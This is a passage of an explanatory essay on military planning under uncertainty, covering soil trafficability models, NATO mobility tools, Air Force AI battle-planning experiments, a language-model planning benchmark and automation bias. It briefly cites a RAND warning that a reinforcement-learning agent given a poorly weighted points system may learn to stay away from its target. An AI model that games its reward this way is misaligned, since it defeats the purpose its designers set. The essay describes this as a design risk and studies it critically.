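The vehicle has a matching number, the vehicle cone index, which is the lowest soil strength that will carry it for a given number of passes. ERDC's engineers measure this index by driving the vehicle through soft soil until it gets stuck, according to Defense Media Network's *ERDC Researchers Support Army and Marine Corps with Vehicle Cone Index Testing*. The centre still uses this decades-old procedure, as Hansen and Parker (2024) explain in *ERDC Soft Soil and Cold Regions Mobility Research*.

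Soil has to be stronger to carry repeated passes than a single one. An Army manual gives a 105-millimetre howitzer a vehicle cone index of 21 for one pass and 49 for 50 passes, so ground with a strength of 30 would carry one gun but not 50 in a column. The depth at which an engineer has to measure soil strength also varies with the vehicle's weight, the soil and the number of passes.

### The chance of getting through

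To make a go or no-go map, planners divide the terrain into cells and compare the estimated soil strength in each cell with the strength the vehicle needs. If the soil is stronger, the cell is "go". Slopes, trees and ditches can rule out more cells.

Suppose a truck needs a soil strength of at least 45 to cross a field. The estimated strength is 60, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20. The estimate is 0.75 standard deviations above the minimum, so the truck has a 77% chance of crossing. After rain, the estimate falls to 40, which is 0.25 standard deviations below the minimum, and the chance drops to 40%. The map changes from "go" to "no-go" without showing either probability.

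A commander needs those figures to decide whether to risk crossing the field. Suppose the cross-country route saves two hours if the truck gets through and adds ten if it gets stuck. Crossing then saves time on average only if the chance of getting through is above 83%, so at 77% the truck should stay on the road, even though the map marks the field "go". If a recovery vehicle is close and getting stuck adds only five hours, the threshold falls to 71%, and the truck should cross.

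Longer routes make this worse. If a route crosses five such fields and the errors in the estimates are independent, the chance of crossing all five is 0.77 to the fifth power, or about 27%. If one mistake in the soil map makes the errors identical, the chance is still 77%. The true figure is probably between the two, but the map would show five green cells in either case.

The standard deviation of 20 may even be too low. Pauly explains in *Modeling and field evaluation of the strength of surface soils* that routing vehicles off-road requires soil strength estimates for cells 5 to 30 metres wide, because strength varies so much from place to place. When researchers compared a model called STRESS with field measurements of the rating cone index, its mean relative error was 37.5%, compared with 47.4% for an existing model. STRESS reproduced the effect of fine particles in the soil but not the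 effects of vegetation and topography.

If the errors follow a bell curve, a mean error of 37.5% corresponds to a standard deviation of about 47%, or 28 points on an estimate of 60. The truck's chance would then be about 70% instead of 77%. With the older model it would be about 66%. The newer model is more accurate, but a commander choosing between the field and the road would often make the same choice with either. Some of the error also comes from the measurements, because people use the penetrometer slightly differently.

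### NATO's mobility models

The NATO Reference Mobility Model estimates how fast a given vehicle can cross each piece of ground, based on soil, slope and obstacles. US Army engineers developed it in the 1960s and 1970s from relationships they found in vehicle tests. Jayakumar and Gerth (2018), in *Next Generation NATO Reference Mobility Model Development and Demonstration*, say that it does not extrapolate to contemporary vehicles. The tool is not AI, but machine-learning models have the same weakness outside their training data.

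Older planning studies also treated the weather crudely. In one, American engineers calculated how ten military vehicles would perform along a route in Thailand. They assigned the soil a strength of 60 or 40 in the dry season and 60 or 35 in the wet season. Those values can help an army decide which truck to buy for the region, but they are too coarse to predict whether a convoy can get through on a given day.

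The successor model relies on physics. One long-standing formula, which the engineer M. G. Bekker developed, relates the pressure p under a wheel or track to the depth z to which it sinks:

p = k × zⁿ,

where k and n depend on the soil, and k also depends on the width of the wheel or track. In a clay with n = 0.5, doubling the pressure makes the vehicle sink four times as deep. In a sand with n = 1.1, it sinks slightly less than twice as deep. The formula can be applied to a vehicle that nobody has built yet, as long as engineers have measured k and n for the soil. More detailed simulations also compute the movement of the suspension and the flow of the soil.

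More than 60 specialists from 16 NATO countries worked on the new model, according to the U.S. Army. In September 2018 they compared its predictions with real runs by a prototype Army vehicle on a test course at Michigan Technological University. A second demonstration took place in May 2022 at a German military test centre in Trier. It used the Marder, a tracked infantry carrier, and the eight-wheeled Boxer, on real ground and in simulation.

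In these demonstrations, the engineers knew the vehicle's weight, tyres and suspension and could sample the soil before the run, so the demonstrations were a good test of the vehicle physics. A planner looking at foreign ground has to estimate the soil, and the STRESS results suggest that this adds a large error. A finished wartime map could therefore be much less accurate than predictions for a test course, even with the same software.

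Truck & Off-Highway Engineering (2022) reported that NATO issued the method as a recommended standard in July 2021 and that the US Army was developing a compliant tool called Mercury. According to NATO's guidance, the original model has more recently come into wider use in decisions about buying vehicles and planning operations. The standard gives allies common methods and benchmarks, but adopting it does not make their soil data more accurate.

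### Machine learning trained on simulations

A typical detailed physics simulation can take weeks on a supercomputer, and a single mobility map requires thousands of them, according to *An Active Learning Framework for Constructing High-fidelity Mobility Maps* (Marple, Gorsich and colleagues, 2020). Army researchers therefore run some of the simulations and train a classifier to predict the results of the rest.

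If engineers choose simulations at random, the number they need grows in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the share of wrong answers they will accept. Marple and colleagues reduced this number by using the classifier's current results to choose the next simulation. Suppose, for example, that an engineer wants to find the steepest slope a vehicle can climb, to within 1% of the possible range. Random trials would take on the order of 100 simulations, but if the engineer always tests the middle of the remaining range, seven are enough. Real maps depend on many variables, so the saving is harder to achieve, but the useful simulations still lie near the border between passable and impassable ground.

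*Learning multiobjective rough terrain traversability* (2022) trained a network with simulated drives over computer-generated terrain, then tested it on scans of real terrain with a resolution of at least 25 centimetres. The network predicted traversability with 90% accuracy. It uses the vehicle's heading and target speed as well as the detailed shape of the ground, which a model based only on local slope and roughness would miss.

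That result is encouraging for rocky or uneven terrain, but the network was predicting how a simulated vehicle would behave, and the simulation did not include soft soil. The network could therefore rate a flat, wet field as ideal. The Army's classifiers have the same limit because they can at best match the simulations they were trained on, and only driving a real vehicle can reveal an error that the simulation and the classifier share.

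### Estimating soil strength from a distance

On ground that engineers can't visit, planners have to infer soil strength from maps, weather data and satellite images. Moisture is the main link. ERDC's note converts moisture into strength with different values for each class of soil. Such formulas commonly have the form

strength = A / mᵇ,

where m is the weight of water as a percentage of the weight of dry soil, and A and b depend on the soil. Suppose b is 3.5 and the strength is 60 when m is 25%. If m rises to 28%, the strength falls to 40. Three percentage points of moisture are enough to turn the truck's field from "go" to "no-go".

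NASA designed its soil moisture satellite, SMAP, to measure moisture in the top five centimetres of soil with an error of no more than 0.04 cubic metres of water per cubic metre of soil. For soil with a dry weight of 1.4 tonnes per cubic metre, that error is about three percentage points of moisture by weight. The satellite could meet this target and still leave a planner unable to tell a soil strength of 60 from one of 40. Its basic measurements also cover cells about 36 kilometres wide, each containing more than a million 30-metre squares.

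Machine learning can combine the coarse measurement with finer data on slope, vegetation and soil type. This may give a much better estimate for each square, but only if the relationships the model has learned also hold in the new place. Sion, Shoop and McDonald (2022) point out in *Evaluation of in-situ relationships between variable soil moisture and soil strength* that laboratory data on moisture and strength mostly leave out the conditions of soil in the ground. They therefore ran field experiments at four sites in the western and midwestern United States.

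*Meteorological data-driven approach for soil passability modeling in GIS using machine learning* (2025) explores ways to estimate the cone index from the output of GFS, the global US weather model, including with a random forest. It concentrates on chernozem, a dark, fertile soil found on flat farmland and across much of Ukraine. Keeping to one soil makes the link between weather and soil strength easier to learn. But the same rain can leave clay slippery and sand firm, so a model that uses only weather data would face a relationship shift as soon as the army reached different soil. A random forest also can't predict ground softer than the softest in its training data, which is a serious fault in a tool meant to warn of mud.

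Few published studies train a trafficability model in one region and test it in another, and fewer still test the tools that military planners use. Existing checks can be very small. Researchers in the Netherlands developed a decision tree that predicts soil class, using a table of what 23 common rocks weather into. They tried it in Konna in Mali and Zamora in Spain, then compared its map of 's-Hertogenbosch, a Dutch city, with soil data from five points. Even if the model had been right at all five, its true accuracy could plausibly have been as low as 55%.

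A better test would leave an entire region out of the training data. Suppose engineers have 50 measurements from each of four sites. Choosing the test points at random would make the model look more accurate than it is, as it does with delivery times, because almost every test point would have a training point nearby. If the engineers train the model on three sites, test it on the fourth, and repeat this for each site, the error will be closer to what an army would face in a new country. They would still have only four regions, and all four might be temperate farmland. The test should also leave out whole seasons, since a model trained on summer measurements may have no data on thawing soil.

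### Vehicles that judge the ground as they drive

An autonomous vehicle can measure some of what a planner has to guess. Cameras show colour and texture, and laser scanners measure shape, but both can be misleading. Tall grass can look like a wall in a laser scan, and a puddle over deep mud looks flat. Vibration and wheel-slip measurements give more information about the ground, but only once the vehicle is driving on it. *A Survey of Traversability Estimation for Mobile Robots* (2022) describes work that found that combining these measurements with camera and laser data can produce more complete and accurate maps.

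The vehicle can also collect its own training data by photographing a patch of ground, driving over it and recording how much its wheels slip. It then learns to predict slip from photographs without anyone labelling them. *Deep Probabilistic Traversability with Test-time Adaptation for Uncertainty-aware Planetary Rover Navigation* (2024) applies this idea to planetary rovers, which also drive on ground that no engineer has visited. Its model estimates the uncertainty of each prediction so that the rover can avoid doubtful ground, and it adapts to new measurements along the way.

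The arithmetic resembles the correction of a weather forecast with a new observation. Suppose a rover's predicted wheel slip is 20%, with a typical error of 15 percentage points, and it measures 50%, with a typical error of 5. The measurement gets a weight of 225 / (225 + 25) = 0.9, so the new estimate is 47%. One bad patch can therefore change the route over similar-looking ground. A rover can stop and wait for a safer choice, but a truck under fire may have to keep moving. If the first patch is deep enough to trap the truck, the new estimate comes too late to change its route.

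The largest public trials in this field come from RACER, an off-road autonomy programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. DARPA reported speeds just under 20 miles per hour (32 km/h) in RACER's first experiment, held in the Californian desert in 2022. In late 2023, uncrewed vehicles drove routes of several miles through brush, rocks and creek crossings in Texas, at up to 30 miles per hour (48 km/h).

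Trials on new terrain are more useful than repeated runs on one course. But the teams improved their software between experiments, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the new ground. To isolate it, a team would have to run the same version of the software on the old and new terrain, count how often the vehicle got stuck or needed help, and compare the results with a human driver's on the same routes. The trials also measure a different skill from the one a planner needs. A vehicle can steer around a bog when it gets there, but staff choosing a route for 200 trucks have to know about the bog days earlier.

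### Mud in Ukraine

When Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, many of its columns kept to paved roads. Some tanks and trucks that left the roads sank into soft fields, and their crews abandoned them. North of Kyiv, a column tens of kilometres long nearly stopped.

Much of the mud was predictable. Russian has a word for it, *rasputitsa*, which refers to the weeks in spring and autumn when thaw or rain makes unpaved roads almost impassable. It had slowed the German army in 1941. A planner could also have estimated how firm the ground would be, because frozen soil carries heavy vehicles and the depth of frost follows a textbook formula:

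depth = √(2kF / L).

Here k is how well frozen soil conducts heat, F is the accumulated cold (degrees below zero multiplied by time) and L is the heat released when the water in a cubic metre of soil freezes. With typical values for moist, bare soil, the ground freezes to about half a metre after ten days at −10°C and about a quarter of a metre after ten days at −2.5°C. Snow cover makes the frost shallower. So even without machine learning, a planner had good reason to expect soft fields after a mild winter such as that of 2021–22.

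Traffic is harder to include because it depends on the plan. If the ground's estimated strength is 60 with a standard deviation of 20, a single howitzer has a 97% chance of crossing, but the ground has a 71% chance of carrying 50 passes. If the estimate falls to 40, those chances fall to 83% and 33%. A scout who drives across safely may therefore give the column false confidence. The forecast can also become wrong because planners follow it, if they send every vehicle over the same "go" field until the field is impassable. To prevent this, the software would have to recompute the map for the number of vehicles each version of the plan sends along each route.

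Ukraine's army also changed the terrain. In the first days of the invasion, it released water from a dam into the Irpin river valley, north-west of Kyiv, and the flood blocked a route to the capital. A model that estimates soil moisture from rainfall could not have predicted this, because rain did not cause the flood. Satellite images could show the flood afterwards, and an intelligence officer who knew about the dam might have warned of it beforehand.

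The public record doesn't show what Russian planners knew about the soil. They may have estimated soil conditions well and judged that they did not matter, since the plan relied on a quick advance along the roads. The fields became important when ambushes and destroyed bridges blocked those roads. The stalled column also suffered from fuel shortages and breakdowns, so its failure can't show how wrong any mobility forecast was.

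Before a war, an army can drive its trucks over similar black soil at home or in an allied country, during the thaw and in summer, and measure how often its maps are wrong. Because it can't take soil samples behind the enemy's border or rehearse a flood that the enemy may later cause, its estimates for that ground need a wider margin of error than the trials produce, based partly on judgement about what the defender could do with its rivers, bridges and roads.

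## Experiments with AI-generated battle plans

A battle plan has to account for the enemy as well as the terrain, because a defender can flood a valley, move a radar, lay an ambush or attack first. A plan is valid if it meets constraints such as having enough fuel for the aircraft, keeping loads within what the trucks can carry and avoiding closed airspace. A good plan must also work when the enemy responds to it.

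Suppose a tool proposes ten ways to move a battalion in one night. All ten are valid because they stay within the limits on fuel and time, but they all cross the same bridge, so an enemy who destroys it defeats every plan. Software can check fuel and travel times in seconds. Testing whether a plan is good requires someone to play the enemy, which takes longer and seldom gives a clear score. The best-known results on AI-generated plans measure validity.

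### How software produces a plan

In optimisation, the oldest of the main methods, analysts write the goal as a formula and the limits as constraints, and a program finds the plan with the highest score. Suppose two aircraft have to watch two river crossings, one rated 10 for importance and the other 6. One aircraft has an infrared camera that would spot the enemy 90% of the time, and the other has a radar that would do so 70% of the time. The program maximises

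Σ vⱼ × pᵢ × xᵢⱼ,

where vⱼ is the importance of crossing j, pᵢ is aircraft i's chance of spotting the enemy, and xᵢⱼ is 1 if aircraft i watches crossing j and 0 if it doesn't. Each aircraft can watch only one crossing, and each crossing gets one aircraft. Sending the camera to the more important crossing scores 10 × 0.9 + 6 × 0.7 = 13.2, while the reverse scores 12.4. Ten aircraft and ten crossings would allow 3.6 million assignments, but standard software finds the best one without trying them all.

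If thick cloud cuts the camera's chance to 20%, the recommended plan scores 6.2 and the reverse scores 8.2. A program still using the clear-sky figures will recommend the wrong plan. The program also represents the enemy only as numbers, such as the importance of each crossing, which analysts base on where they expect an attack. Analysts can have the program search for the plan whose worst outcome is least bad, as in the example of the two convoy routes, but the search covers only enemy moves that someone has listed.

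Reinforcement learning replaces the formula with practice. A program called an agent plays through a simulated battle many times, receives points for the results and gradually learns which actions lead to more points. One common rule, slightly simplified, updates the agent's estimate of an action's value after each try:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (points received + value of the next situation − old estimate).

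If the agent's estimate for turning north is 5, the turn earns no points, and it leads to a situation with an estimate of 15, then a learning rate of α = 0.1 raises the estimate for the turn to 6. After enough simulated battles, the agent can choose an action for a new situation almost immediately.

The designers decide what earns an agent points, and small choices can have large effects. In *Air Dominance Through Machine Learning*, an early RAND study of AI for planning air missions, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) warned that the points system can change an agent's behaviour drastically and unexpectedly. For example, an agent that loses points for each of its aircraft shot down, and gains too few for completing the mission, may learn to stay away from the target.

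The enemy in reinforcement learning is part of the simulator. Programmers either write a script for it or let the agent play against copies of itself, which is called self-play. Self-play can produce tactics that no programmer thought of, but the agent practises against opponents that learned in the same simulator and follow the same rules.

The third method uses language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025) describes COA-GPT, which puts military doctrine and expert knowledge into the model's prompt, the text it responds to. The commander adds the mission as text or an image, and the model returns courses of action within seconds. Developers can connect such a model to planning software that calculates fuel and travel times or simulates the battle, then have the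 model revise any plan that fails.

A language model's information about the enemy comes from the intelligence reports in the prompt and anything in its training texts about how similar armies fight. Once an officer describes a new enemy tactic in the prompt, the model can adjust its plan without retraining, which neither a fixed formula nor a trained agent can do. If nobody has reported the tactic yet, the plan will probably reflect older accounts of how the enemy fights.

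### The Air Force's planning sprints

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Software developers worked for about two weeks alongside air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a battle. The Air Force then compared the crews' work with and without the developers' new tools. A larger experiment, MASH, followed in 2026.

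| Experiment | Task | Speed, according to the Air Force | Quality, according to the Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Battle management decisions | Seven times faster | No more mistakes than people made |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Choosing a weapon for a target | 10 plans in 8 seconds, against 3 in 16 minutes | On par with people |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Writing courses of action | Up to 90% faster | 97% valid for the best tool, 48% for people |
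| MASH, May 2026 | Three tasks in sequence | Five or six tasks in the time of one | No figure in the first reports |

The second experiment used a generic scenario in which one side attacks the other from the air. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, about 300 per problem. No one can read 300 options during a battle, so the accuracy of the top few matters much more than the number produced. The tools ranked their suggestions, but the Air Force's figures cover all of them together.

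Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, told reporters that one company's recommendations were valid about 70% of the time. He estimated that a single correction would have raised this to more than 90%, but that figure does not come from another run. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, Captain Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, said that the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message.

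Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force gave a more cautious account at a conference in September 2025. He said the tools were much faster than the human staff and produced more plans, but "they weren't necessarily completely viable". In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a tool that proposes an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather. The program in the river-crossing example, which had no figure for cloud, made the same mistake. He blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in all the checks, and expected later versions to do better.

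Developers can fix that fault by adding a rule about cloud. But they have to know that the rule is missing, and an army is least likely to know this when it fights somewhere new. A tool with complete rules for the Nevada desert might have none for ice on aircraft wings in the Arctic.

The reported gains in speed depend on how they are calculated. Ohlund described the recommendations as 16 times faster. Claude's figures imply that the software finished all its plans 120 times faster than the staff finished theirs, and Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) compared the time per plan and reported 400 times. None of these figures includes the time an officer needs to check the plans. If each check took two minutes, checking ten plans would take 20 minutes, longer than the staff took to write three.

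### A score of 97% against 48%

For the third experiment, six companies and an Air Force team built tools that write whole courses of action, and American, Canadian and British operators took part. The problems included planning an air strike, rerouting aircraft after damage to their home base and protecting a disabled Navy ship. Henley reported in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the human crews' plans. The crews typically needed about 19 minutes.

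The 97% is the best tool's score, and it is inflated because that tool was picked after the test. If seven tools all had a true validity rate of 85% and each wrote 30 plans, the best would score about 93% on average by luck. Such luck can't explain a gap of 49 percentage points. But Henley gives no scores for the other tools, so an army that bought one would not know how often its plans would be valid.

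The human score may be unusually low. Ohlund said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* that the organisers had deliberately taken the operators outside their normal training. Most knew only air operations, but they had an hour to solve problems that also involved ships, satellites and electronic warfare. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The operators also worked with unclassified approximations of their usual data.

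The human operators and the software started from the same briefing of about 20 pages, which included spreadsheets on missiles and jammers. Under pressure, the operators forgot or misremembered some of it. The company behind the winning tool had reorganised the spreadsheets and converted the text into a form its software could use. The operators might have forgotten less with an equally well-prepared summary, and the software might have done worse with the original documents.

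Like the crews in Las Vegas, officers entering an unfamiliar war would have to combine weapons they had never used together, with little time to read about them. Software that applies every figure in a briefing could prevent many mistakes. But the experiment's briefing gave each weapon's chance of success against a given target. Against a new enemy, many of those figures would be guesses, and a plan that followed them perfectly could still fail.

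The experiment also tested new weather only in a limited way, because the simulation could not fully include weather. Staff instead announced its effects, for example by declaring an airfield closed. A tool that responds well to such an announcement may still choose the wrong sensor for a cloudy day.

It is unclear who scored the plans, whether the judges knew which ones came from software, and whether the simulated enemy reacted. If the enemy did not react, the scores measure only validity. The tool's plans were valid about twice as often as the human crews' (97% against 48%). If a plan must also survive the enemy's response to succeed, the crews' valid plans would have to survive about twice as often as the tool's to match its success rate. That is a large difference, but it could occur if the tool always chose the most efficient approach route and the enemy learned to wait there.

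Staff could also reduce the handicap with ordinary software that checks fuel, range and timing and returns invalid plans for correction before they reach the commander. The experiment compared a tool that could both write and check plans with people who had no such software, so some of the tool's lead may come from the checking.

Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use and that writing courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out. In May 2026 the Air Force tried linking several steps. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management experiment* describes how three tools from different companies, used in sequence, identified possible threats, matched them with available forces and generated courses of action. Captain Adam Sochia said his team completed five or six tasks in the time it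 had previously needed for one.

Ohlund said the data analysis was still under way, but early trends showed a large gain in speed. However, if each of three linked tools is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the whole chain is right only 73% of the time. Officers who see only the final plan might not notice if the first tool mistook a decoy for a radar.

A Space Force officer led the crew in another DASH experiment in summer 2026. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* covers workload, teamwork and faster purchasing, but gives no new comparison of plan quality. The 97% and 48% from 2025 therefore remain the programme's most informative figures on quality, despite their weaknesses.

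### Fixed problems and sudden threats

The RAND series that included the back-test on A-10C parts also has a volume on route planning, published in January 2024. In it, Keller Scholl, Zhang and colleagues studied aircraft that have to get through enemy air defences. They compared reinforcement learning with an optimisation method in RAND's own simulation. Reinforcement learning typically did worse, which did not surprise them, because optimisation is designed for problems with a clear goal and fixed conditions.

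The result changes when a threat appears during the flight, because the program has to optimise the route again after a new missile battery switches on. An aircraft flying at 800 km/h covers 67 km in five minutes, which may be too far to fly before getting a new route. A trained agent can suggest a turn within seconds, even if a slower method would have found a better one. Zhang and colleagues recommended using AI for the immediate response, giving operators time to work out a better plan with their usual methods.

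This speed protects an aircraft against a familiar threat in an unexpected place. An agent that has practised against thousands of simulated missile batteries can respond to another one wherever it appears. If the enemy fields a missile with twice the range, the agent may turn away too late, because it learned the safe distance from the old missile. The optimiser would make the same mistake until someone updated the range in its data, but that means changing only one entry, whereas the agent might need retraining.

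The RAND study is dated, because AI has changed a great deal since 2024, but newer work on reinforcement learning in combat simulations has not clearly overturned its result. *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach* (2025) reviews studies up to 2024 and concludes that learned agents in combat simulations had yet to surpass people or programs with hand-written rules. The agents often did well in small battles but poorly in larger ones, so the paper proposes combining them with scripted agents. *Exploring the Feasibility and Utility of Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control* (Walsh, Menthe and colleagues, 2021) had also recommended mixed methods, partly because military command differs so much from the games researchers use to develop AI.

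### Unfamiliar opponents and maps in games

Games are the easiest place to change the enemy while keeping everything else the same. *Artificial Generals Intelligence* (2025) describes an agent for Generals.io, an online strategy game, that was first trained to imitate past play and then played against itself. An agent that also received rewards for gaining more land, troops and castles than its opponent won 71.9% of games against a plain self-play agent. Training it against a population of opponents made it more robust against different styles of play.

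An army could train a planning agent in the same way, against simulated enemies that are cautious, reckless or deceptive. The training would help if the real enemy resembled one of these or a mixture of several. It probably wouldn't help if the enemy accepted losses the designers had ruled out as absurd.

*Playing Hex and Counter Wargames using Reinforcement Learning and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) tested an agent in a board wargame with infantry and armour on randomly generated maps. The trained network did well against an opponent that moved at random, but won only about 60% of games against a scripted opponent called Goal Rush. The researchers then added Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many possible moves and replies before choosing a move. With search, the agent won 92.8% of games as the first player and 80% as the second.

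Search helped so much because the program had the rules and could compute the result of every move. A military planner would need a simulator that predicts the results of real moves, including the enemy's replies. A wrong simulator would make the search give the wrong plan a high rating. The maps also tested new terrain only mildly, since the generator used the same four types of ground in training and testing.

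A third experiment changed both the map and the opponent. It used StarWM, a world model for StarCraft II, a computer game in which players build up an economy and fight with armies. A world model predicts what will happen after a given action, so that a planner can compare actions before choosing one. *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (2026) tested StarWM, without retraining, on a map it had not seen and against the game's built-in opponent at the "Hard" level.

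StarWM still gave the best predictions on most measures of the economy, the state of development and the player's own side. The main exception was a measure of the enemy's side. This would be expected if a player's own factories and troops follow the same rules on every map, while a new opponent uses its factories and troops differently. However, this was one small test, and the opponent was a program with fixed patterns of play. The model's predictions also got worse when it had to predict twice as far ahead, and military planners usually have to predict hours or days ahead.

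In all these games, the program had already encountered the abilities of both sides' pieces. Cheap attack drones changed what forces could do, which is a harder test for a program than a new map or a new style of play.

### Language models as staff officers

In October 2026, researchers mostly from the company Scale AI published *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero et al., 2026), a test of how well language models handle the start of military planning. *MA-Bench* gave 20 models ten invented crises, each described in ten to twelve documents. The models had to write a mission analysis, in which a staff works out its tasks, limits, assumptions and risks before proposing a course of action. None of the documents had appeared on the internet, so the models could not have memorised them, though their training data probably included the doctrine behind them.

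Military planners wrote 1,257 requirements for the ten scenarios. Important requirements carry more weight, from 2 to 9 points, and specific mistakes cost 5 or 9 points. The score is

(points for requirements met − points for mistakes made) / points for all requirements.

Suppose a scenario had two critical requirements worth 9 points each and a lesser one worth 5. A model that met one critical requirement and the lesser one, but made a 5-point mistake, would score (14 − 5) / 23 = 0.39.

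The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the items right and scored 0.57. Across all models, 58% of answers were right when a single document stated the fact, 49% when the model had to combine several facts, and 33% when it had to infer a judgement that no document contained. The models were good at repeating the limits on an operation. They were weakest at listing what the commander still needed to find out (31%) and identifying the coming points of decision (38%), the parts of a mission analysis that prepare a staff for an enemy's next move.

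About six in ten failures were omissions. In one scenario, a document named seven partner governments, but Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 mentioned only "willing regional partners". A logistics officer can't ask an unnamed partner for the use of a port, but a reader in a hurry would probably accept the phrase because it isn't wrong. On average, the models also made three to five of the listed mistakes per brief, such as treating an unconfirmed report as a fact.

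The 3,000-word limit on each brief caused some of the omissions. Without it, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.08 higher and the older GPT-5.4 scored 0.12 higher. Giving models more time to reason changed their scores by at most 0.08, and sometimes lowered them. A content filter cut off nine of Claude Fable 5.1's briefs, including all of those for one crisis. A headquarters that relied on a single model could lose its help if the subject of the war triggered such a filter.

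The test has no human baseline. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues say a planning team needs a week or more to write such a brief, so they spent the experts' time on the requirements instead. A human staff might also miss a third of the items, especially in a hurry, so the 62% result doesn't show that models are worse than the officers they would assist.

Another AI model graded the briefs. It agreed with the majority of four trained planners on 78% of the items where there was a majority. The planners agreed only moderately with one another, scoring 0.42 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Because even experts often differ on whether a brief meets a requirement, the scores are somewhat uncertain.

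At lower levels of command, the choice of a course of action depends more on hills, woods and lines of fire. Schroder, Raskin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning*, adapted Palantir's commercial AI platform to write courses of action for battalions and tested it on scenarios drafted by senior military professionals. It showed promise in some scenarios, but its output was inconsistent and it misinterpreted some data. It also could not handle graphics well, which is a serious gap because a battalion's plan is largely drawn on a map.

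The 3rd Mobile Brigade of the US Army's 101st Airborne Division reached a similar view in the field. It spent a year adding language models to its staff sections and took them to a training centre in Louisiana in April 2026, where it fought a live opposing force. Its commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, said in Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026) that the staff had not used the models to develop courses of action. He thought they "don't really understand three-dimensional space", but he saw a use for AI in testing plans that people had made.

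The brigade did use the models for mission analysis and for writing orders. It could send a first warning order in under half an hour, and its battalions had their defence orders ready 72 hours ahead of time. They used the extra time to rehearse and build more obstacles. According to Bell, the defence held against three simulated chemical attacks and an attempt to break through with robots.

The plan faced human opponents who wanted to win, which is a better test than a validity score. But the officers made the plan, and no similar brigade fought the same battle without AI. Bell's explanation is plausible because AI helped by saving time, which is easy to measure. The MA-Bench results suggest that the AI drafts may have had gaps, since the brigade used language models for the same step in which the best model missed more than a third of the items. Officers who know their own brigade can fill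 many such gaps if they read the draft closely.

### When the advice is wrong

Claude and Ohlund both want people to make the final decision. That protects an army only if those people notice bad plans, and the flaws in the July experiment were subtle. If 30% of a tool's plans were invalid, and an officer caught half of those while approving all the valid ones, about 18% of the approved plans would be invalid.

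In a laboratory experiment published in 1999, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick showed how people can miss an automated aid's errors. Students in a simulated cockpit monitored gauges that were always right, and some also had an automated aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed more of the events it failed to report than students without it did. Some also followed its advice when the gauges contradicted it.

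The experiment is old, and it tested students in a simple simulation rather than officers judging a battle plan. Officers may be more careful because lives depend on the decision, but their task is also harder, since no gauge shows them the right answer. The students' failure to notice missing events resembles the omissions problem in MA-Bench, where the draft contains no wrong sentence for a reader to find.

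Officers may use AI most when they are least able to check its output. At the Marine Corps Command and Staff College, a small number of students used a language model in four planning exercises in 2024–25. Chapa and Cantu (2025) found in *Human-Machine Planning* that the students used it mostly early in planning and for subjects outside their own field. One artillery officer expected it to add little in his own field but was much keener to use it when he played a supply or information planner.

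An artillery officer who plays a supply planner may well get a better answer from the model than from their own guess, but they may not notice if the draft omits fuel for the generators. Chapa and Cantu used surveys and usage records and did not measure the quality of the plans, so it is unclear how often officers missed such errors. In a large staff, a supply officer can check the supply section of the draft. The college's biggest exercise had such specialists, and they felt less need to ask the model.

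As officers get used to the software, their trust in it can grow faster than their checking improves. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in the third DASH experiment, was sceptical at first but told Henley that some of the software's plans were "about 80% solutions" and that this increased her trust in it. Treating a plan as a starting point is reasonable as long as the officer has the time and knowledge to find the other 20%.

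People can also reject advice that would have helped them. The War Zone describes DARPA tests in which a pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could support the flight, because he was sure it would endanger him. An experiment on AI-generated plans should therefore include some plans with deliberate errors and some that are sound but unusual, and count how many of each the officers approve. If they approve both at the same rate, their review does not improve the quality of the plans.

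## Reports from units and wars

Staff experiments and games leave out much of what happens in a real war, such as broken radio links, exhausted crews and an enemy fighting to survive. Reports from units and wars cover these conditions, but they rarely record both what a tool predicted and what then happened. The most precise figures are for image recognition software, which marks objects such as tanks and missiles in pictures. Planners use its output to judge where the enemy is and how strong it is.

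### Missiles from a new angle

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence officer in the US Air Force, described the failure of an experimental target-recognition program. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program performed well on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. When it then received data from a different sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right about 25% of the time.

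The 90% was the program's own confidence in its answers, not a score its developers had measured, so the program was badly overconfident.

Viewing a missile from above changes the image but not the correct answer, so this was an input shift. Simpson blamed the training data, which is plausible, but the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the test can't show which change did the most harm. A developer of driverless cars could fill such a gap by photographing more streets, but an air force can't easily photograph Russian or Chinese missiles from every side.

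### Maven in snow

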